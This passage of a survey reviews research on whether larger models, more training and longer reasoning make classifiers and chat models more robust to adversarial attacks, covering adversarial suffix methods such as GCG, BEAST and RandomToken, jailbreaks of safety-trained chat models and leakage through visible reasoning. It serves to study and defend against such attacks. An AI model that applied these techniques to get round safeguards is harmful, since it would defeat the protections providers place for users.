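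But it doesn't imply that a large model will be smooth. A network with 267 million parameters exceeds the threshold, but ordinary training doesn't favour a smooth function over a jagged one that fits just as well. Smoothness doesn't guarantee useful answers either. Bubeck and Sellke describe a function with about $nd$ parameters that stores every training image, returns the correct label there and fades to 0 at a distance of 1. This function is smooth and fits the training data, but it returns 0 for a typical new image.

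The threshold of 154 million parameters is also probably too high, because real photographs vary in far fewer ways than their pixel count allows. Bubeck and Sellke hope that the theorem still applies when this smaller "effective" dimension replaces the pixel count. For MNIST, they take it to be between 15 and 150, which gives a threshold of 1 to 10 million parameters. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments on MNIST, robust accuracy jumped from roughly 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million.

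Applied to ImageNet, the same reasoning gives an estimate of 10 to 100 billion parameters, at least ten times as many as the robustly trained networks of 2021 had. Bubeck and Sellke call these comparisons highly speculative. Their theorem concerns straight-line distance and training error, whereas the MNIST experiments used the $p = \infty$ distance and measured accuracy on new images.

The theorem also doesn't apply if a developer stops training before the model begins to memorise noise. Training a large network and then teaching a small one to imitate it doesn't help, because almost the same bound applies to the small network.

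### Larger image classifiers

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defended image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that includes improved versions of PGD. On CIFAR-10 with $\epsilon = 8/255$, the best robust accuracy rose from 44% for Mądry and colleagues' original method to 71% in 2023. The leading models were often very large, so two groups tested how much of the improvement came from scale.

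Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 CIFAR-10 classifiers with up to 266 million parameters. They also varied the loss, the strength of the training attack and whether the classifier saw a million generated images. Taking the best classifier at each level of computation, they found that

$$\text{robust accuracy} \propto (\text{training computation})^{0.01}.$$

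Doubling the computation multiplies robust accuracy by $2^{0.01}$, or about 1.007, so an accuracy of 60% would rise to about 60.4%, while the electricity bill would nearly double.

This formula is too pessimistic as a forecast. The best of the 320 classifiers reached a robust accuracy of only 60.14%. When Debenedetti and colleagues rebuilt a published method with a reported 63.58%, they got 59.92% and couldn't find the reason. They trained each set-up only once because repeats were too expensive. Their results also suggest that model size matters more when the classifier has extra training images, and they used at most a million extra images.

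Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used up to 300 million generated images. Their largest classifier reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, a record at the time, and 93.68% on unaltered images. By their formula for training computation, this classifier took about 30 to 40 times as much as the largest set-up tested by Debenedetti and colleagues, whose power law would have predicted about 62% accuracy under attack.

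There is little sign of rapid progress since then. In 2026, Huang, Chen and Lin trained a classifier to imitate a diffusion model and reached 72.0%, though they may have used less computation.

Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a formula for the loss of a classifier with $N$ parameters that sees $D$ training images:

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E.$$

Enlarging the model shrinks only the first term, so a bigger network barely helps if the second term is larger. The fitted exponents imply that a developer should enlarge the model and the dataset at about the same rate. With four times the computation, it is best to use roughly twice the parameters and twice the images. The last term, $E$, remains however large the model and dataset become, though better generated images lower it a little.

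By this rule, the 267-million-parameter network that held the record in early 2023 was too large for its training data. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a network with 79 million parameters on more images. Robust accuracy rose from 70.7% to 71.6%, even though the network had fewer than the 154 million parameters calculated above. This result doesn't refute Bubeck and Sellke, whose theorem covers only models that memorise noise and whose threshold for real photographs is uncertain.

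The formula predicts the ceiling near 90% mentioned earlier. Reaching that ceiling would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 data-centre graphics processors. That is hundreds of millions of times the computation used for the 73.71% model.

The ceiling may come from the test images rather than the models. Bartoldson and colleagues collected the 2,629 altered images that their best classifier got wrong, and three members of the team tried to label them. Average human accuracy was 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling, assuming that people would label all the other images correctly. The researchers judged 727 of the images invalid because they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. For 39% of these, most of the labellers also chose the wrong class. Without the invalid images, the classifier's robust accuracy was 79.5% and estimated human accuracy was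 96.5%.

The human figures come from only three colleagues and an attack aimed at the classifier, so they don't measure how well people would resist an attack designed to fool people. But perturbations within a budget of 8/255 evidently sometimes change what such tiny pictures show, and a larger model can't correct that.

### Text classifiers from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters

Howe and colleagues used ten models from the open Pythia family, which have a consistent design and the same training text, so they differ almost only in size. They also used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They trained each model as a classifier on 20,000 examples per task, none of them adversarial.

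Two of the six classification tasks were recognising spam and telling positive film reviews from negative ones. Another two were picking the more helpful of two chatbot conversations and picking the more harmless. The last two, used only with the Pythia models, were mechanical checks of whether two passwords matched and whether the first of two words was longer.

Every attack added a short string of tokens to the end of the text, but they needed different levels of access:

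- **GCG**, the method described earlier, uses the model's weights to choose ten tokens.
- **BEAST** builds up a string of 25 tokens one at a time, keeping the candidates that most raise the probability of a wrong answer, so it needs scores but no weights.
- **RandomToken** tries ten random tokens after another until the label changes, which requires only the label.

Larger Pythia models were often more robust against GCG, most clearly on film reviews. On spam, however, the attack succeeded more often against the model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Size made no difference on the word-length task. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on film reviews and harmlessness, but not on spam, and showed no clear trend on helpfulness. The results for the other attacks were similarly mixed.

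Differences in basic ability can't explain the film-review result. Even the least accurate Pythia model classified 86% of unaltered reviews correctly, and the attack success rate excludes reviews that a model misclassified before the attack. Success rates can't be compared across tasks, because GCG ran for ten rounds on some tasks and two on others.

Size had a smaller effect in the Qwen2.5 family, perhaps because its sizes span a narrower range. Howe and colleagues also suspect that its enormous training set, much of it written by larger models, reduced the effect of size. If so, a small model can gain some robustness from its training data.

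For the generative task, Howe and colleagues attacked the chat versions of Qwen2.5 with GCG to see whether the models would answer harmful requests they had previously refused. The attack's success rate fell steadily as model size increased. But size alone may not explain the trend, because the developer had given these versions safety training, and even without an attack the smallest refused only about 56% of harmful requests, compared with 98% for the largest. Howe and colleagues think larger models learned more from the same safety training.

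More computation reliably helped the attacker. If $\rho$ is the success rate and $\kappa$ the computation spent on an attack, the results roughly follow

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = 10^{b}\kappa^{a}.$$

The left side is the odds of success. With $a = 1$, doubling the computation doubles the odds, for example from 1 to 99 to 2 to 99. Larger models usually had a smaller $a$, so extra computation helped the attacker less, but RandomToken showed the opposite pattern on the word-length task.

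Each query to a larger model takes more computation, which makes attacks more expensive for someone running the model themselves. For an attacker using an online service, the cost depends on the number and price of queries. Larger Pythia models took more rounds to mislead, but Qwen2.5 models of different sizes took about the same number. A service that charged the same for every Qwen2.5 model would therefore get little protection from offering the largest.

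### Size with adversarial training

Howe and colleagues then adversarially trained the classifiers, using Pythia models of every size and Qwen2.5 models up to 7 billion parameters. In each round, they used GCG to create 200 new adversarial texts against the current model, then trained it on a mixture of 1,000 clean and adversarial examples. They strengthened the attack with each round.

On several tasks, five rounds reduced the success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on clean text usually stayed the same or improved, unlike in the image tests described earlier.

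Larger models reached a given level of robustness in fewer rounds of training. They probably start with more useful knowledge of language, so they need fewer examples to learn that the odd string at the end of the input is irrelevant. However, each round takes more computation on a larger model, and the total was higher. A large model therefore suits a developer with few adversarial examples, but a small one may be better when computation is limited. Large models that started with an advantage kept it during training but didn't extend it.

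Even a little adversarial training made attacks much harder. On spam, attacks using a millionth of the computation of a Pythia model's original training succeeded about half the time before adversarial training and less than 10% of the time after it. The adversarial training took about ten times as much computation as one such attack on one email.

During training, the adversarial strings had always come at the end of a text. When Howe and colleagues inserted the string 90% of the way through, large models kept most of their robustness, while smaller ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When the string came at the beginning, no size of model reliably resisted it, although the researchers ran this resource-intensive test only once.

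An adversarial string near the end of the input still resembles the attack used in training, so a model that has learned to ignore irrelevant text there can ignore this string too. A string at the start, however, affects how a language model processes everything after it. Larger models generalised further from their training examples, but not far enough for a developer to safely leave a likely attack position out of the training data.

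Training against GCG also protected models of every size against BEAST, a weaker attack, though larger models benefited no more than smaller ones. Training against RandomToken reduced GCG's success rate on small models from above 95% to below 75%, but helped larger models little. Howe and colleagues suspect that learning to expect a strange string is enough to fix the simplest errors, which larger models no longer made.

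**Which side gains from more computation.** Howe and colleagues also calculated how much computation an attacker needs for a 2% success rate after different amounts of adversarial training. Over the range tested, the relation is roughly

$$\text{attack computation} \propto (\text{defence computation})^{s}, \qquad s < 1.$$

The measured value of $s$ was below 1 for every model size, so attacks would succeed more often if both sides doubled their computation. If $s$ were 0.5 (an invented figure), for example, a developer who quadrupled the computation used for adversarial training would only force the attacker to double theirs. The developer did even worse when the attacker moved the string.

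Attackers also needed more compute against larger models after the same amount of adversarial training. If that continued, Howe and colleagues argue, attacking a sufficiently large model could eventually take more compute than defending it. This projection goes well beyond their data. Part of the increase comes from running a larger model, which a customer of an online service doesn't pay for directly. However, a developer only has to train the model once, while the attacker in this calculation has to run a new attack for every input.

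### Large and small misinformation filters

*Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion, 2023) compared text classifiers and found that newer, larger models were often easier to mislead than BERT. The attackers could see each classifier's scores and send unlimited queries. They used eight methods, including TextFooler and BERT-Attack, which mostly replace words or characters rather than adding strings of gibberish.

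The researchers measured success with the BODEGA score. A text scores 0 if its label doesn't change. Otherwise, the score is the text's similarity to the original in meaning multiplied by its similarity in spelling, each between 0 and 1, so an attack scores well only if it changes the label with slight edits. The table gives the average score of the best attack in each case. In the targeted tests, the attacker had to make unreliable content pass as credible.

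| Task | BERT, targeted | Gemma 7B, targeted | BERT, untargeted | Gemma 7B, untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan news | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Propaganda | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Fact checking | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Rumours | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.21 |

Attacks on Gemma, an open language model from Google, were up to 27% more successful than those on BERT, according to the paper's summary. That figure comes from the targeted fact-checking test, where the score was 0.41 for BERT and 0.52 for Gemma. Gemma 7B did worse than BERT in five of the eight comparisons and better in three, including both comparisons on hyperpartisan news. Some of the smaller differences could be due to chance, because each task had only about 400 texts and the targeted tests had fewer.

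BERT and Gemma also differed in how they were trained. Przybyła and colleagues adjusted all of BERT's weights for each task, but to save computation they trained Gemma with QLoRA, which stores the model at reduced precision and trains only a small set of added weights. This could have made Gemma less robust. Both sizes of Gemma were trained this way, and the 7B model was slightly easier to mislead than the 2B model in the targeted fact-checking and rumour tests but harder in the other two.

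The smallest classifier, with about a million parameters, scored worst on every task. It also had no earlier language training, which may explain its weakness. This result and those of Howe and colleagues make a very small model a poor choice under attack, but neither study gives a general reason to replace a medium-sized classifier with a much larger one.

### More computation for each answer

A developer can also keep a model the same size and let it reason for longer before it answers. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested this on OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini. As the models reasoned more, many kinds of attack succeeded less often, and in many cases the success rate approached zero. The researchers did no adversarial training for these tasks and didn't tell the models what kind of attack to expect.

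Zaremba and colleagues acknowledge important exceptions. *Trading Test-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, a short summary of the study, lists among them some tests from StrongREJECT, the collection of harmful requests that Howe and colleagues also used. Longer reasoning can help a model notice that a planted instruction is irrelevant to its task. It may help less when the model has to decide whether a request is acceptable, because more thought won't necessarily settle an ambiguous rule.

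*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) repeated the test on open reasoning models. When only the final answer counted, more reasoning improved robustness or left it unchanged. But it consistently made the models less robust in all three attack settings when the attacker could also see the reasoning.

The more steps a model's reasoning has, the more chances it has to reveal something it should withhold. If each step has a 0.1% chance of doing so, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% after 100 steps and 63% after 1,000. This can happen even if the final answer is a refusal. OpenAI's reasoning models hide these steps from users, but anyone who runs an open model can read them.

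Extra reasoning also can't easily correct a model's misperception of a misleading input. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) tested this on models that accept images and had received different amounts of adversarial training. Extra computation helped most in models that were already robust. The paper's explanation is that a model can use its reasoning to follow safety instructions only if it can still make sense of the attacked input, which is more likely when the input resembles its training data.

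That would fit the transfer attacks on commercial models described earlier, in which extended reasoning made little difference.

### Size in the newest commercial models

Researchers can't isolate the effect of size from the evidence on current commercial models, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish parameter counts for their newest models. Each release also changes the training data, the safety training and often the filters around the model.

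In the 2026 transfer tests by Zhao and colleagues, the results for GPT-6 Astra and the smaller GPT-6 Luna overlapped, so Astra had no clear advantage. The two models may also use a similar component to process images.

Results from attacks on safeguards are different, but no easier to interpret. Zhang and colleagues' text-only attack succeeded much less often against Claude Sonnet 4 than against the older Sonnet 3.5. Sonnet 4 may be larger, but Anthropic had also had time to train it against known attacks. A more capable model can also sometimes give an attacker a better signal.

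To separate these effects, a provider would have to give several sizes of one model the same safety training and attack each size before and after that training. Howe and colleagues did this with adversarial training for classifiers, but their largest model had 11.6 billion parameters and chose between two labels. A commercial assistant writes free-form replies and may also read web pages or use tools, which gives an attacker many more places to put an adversarial input.
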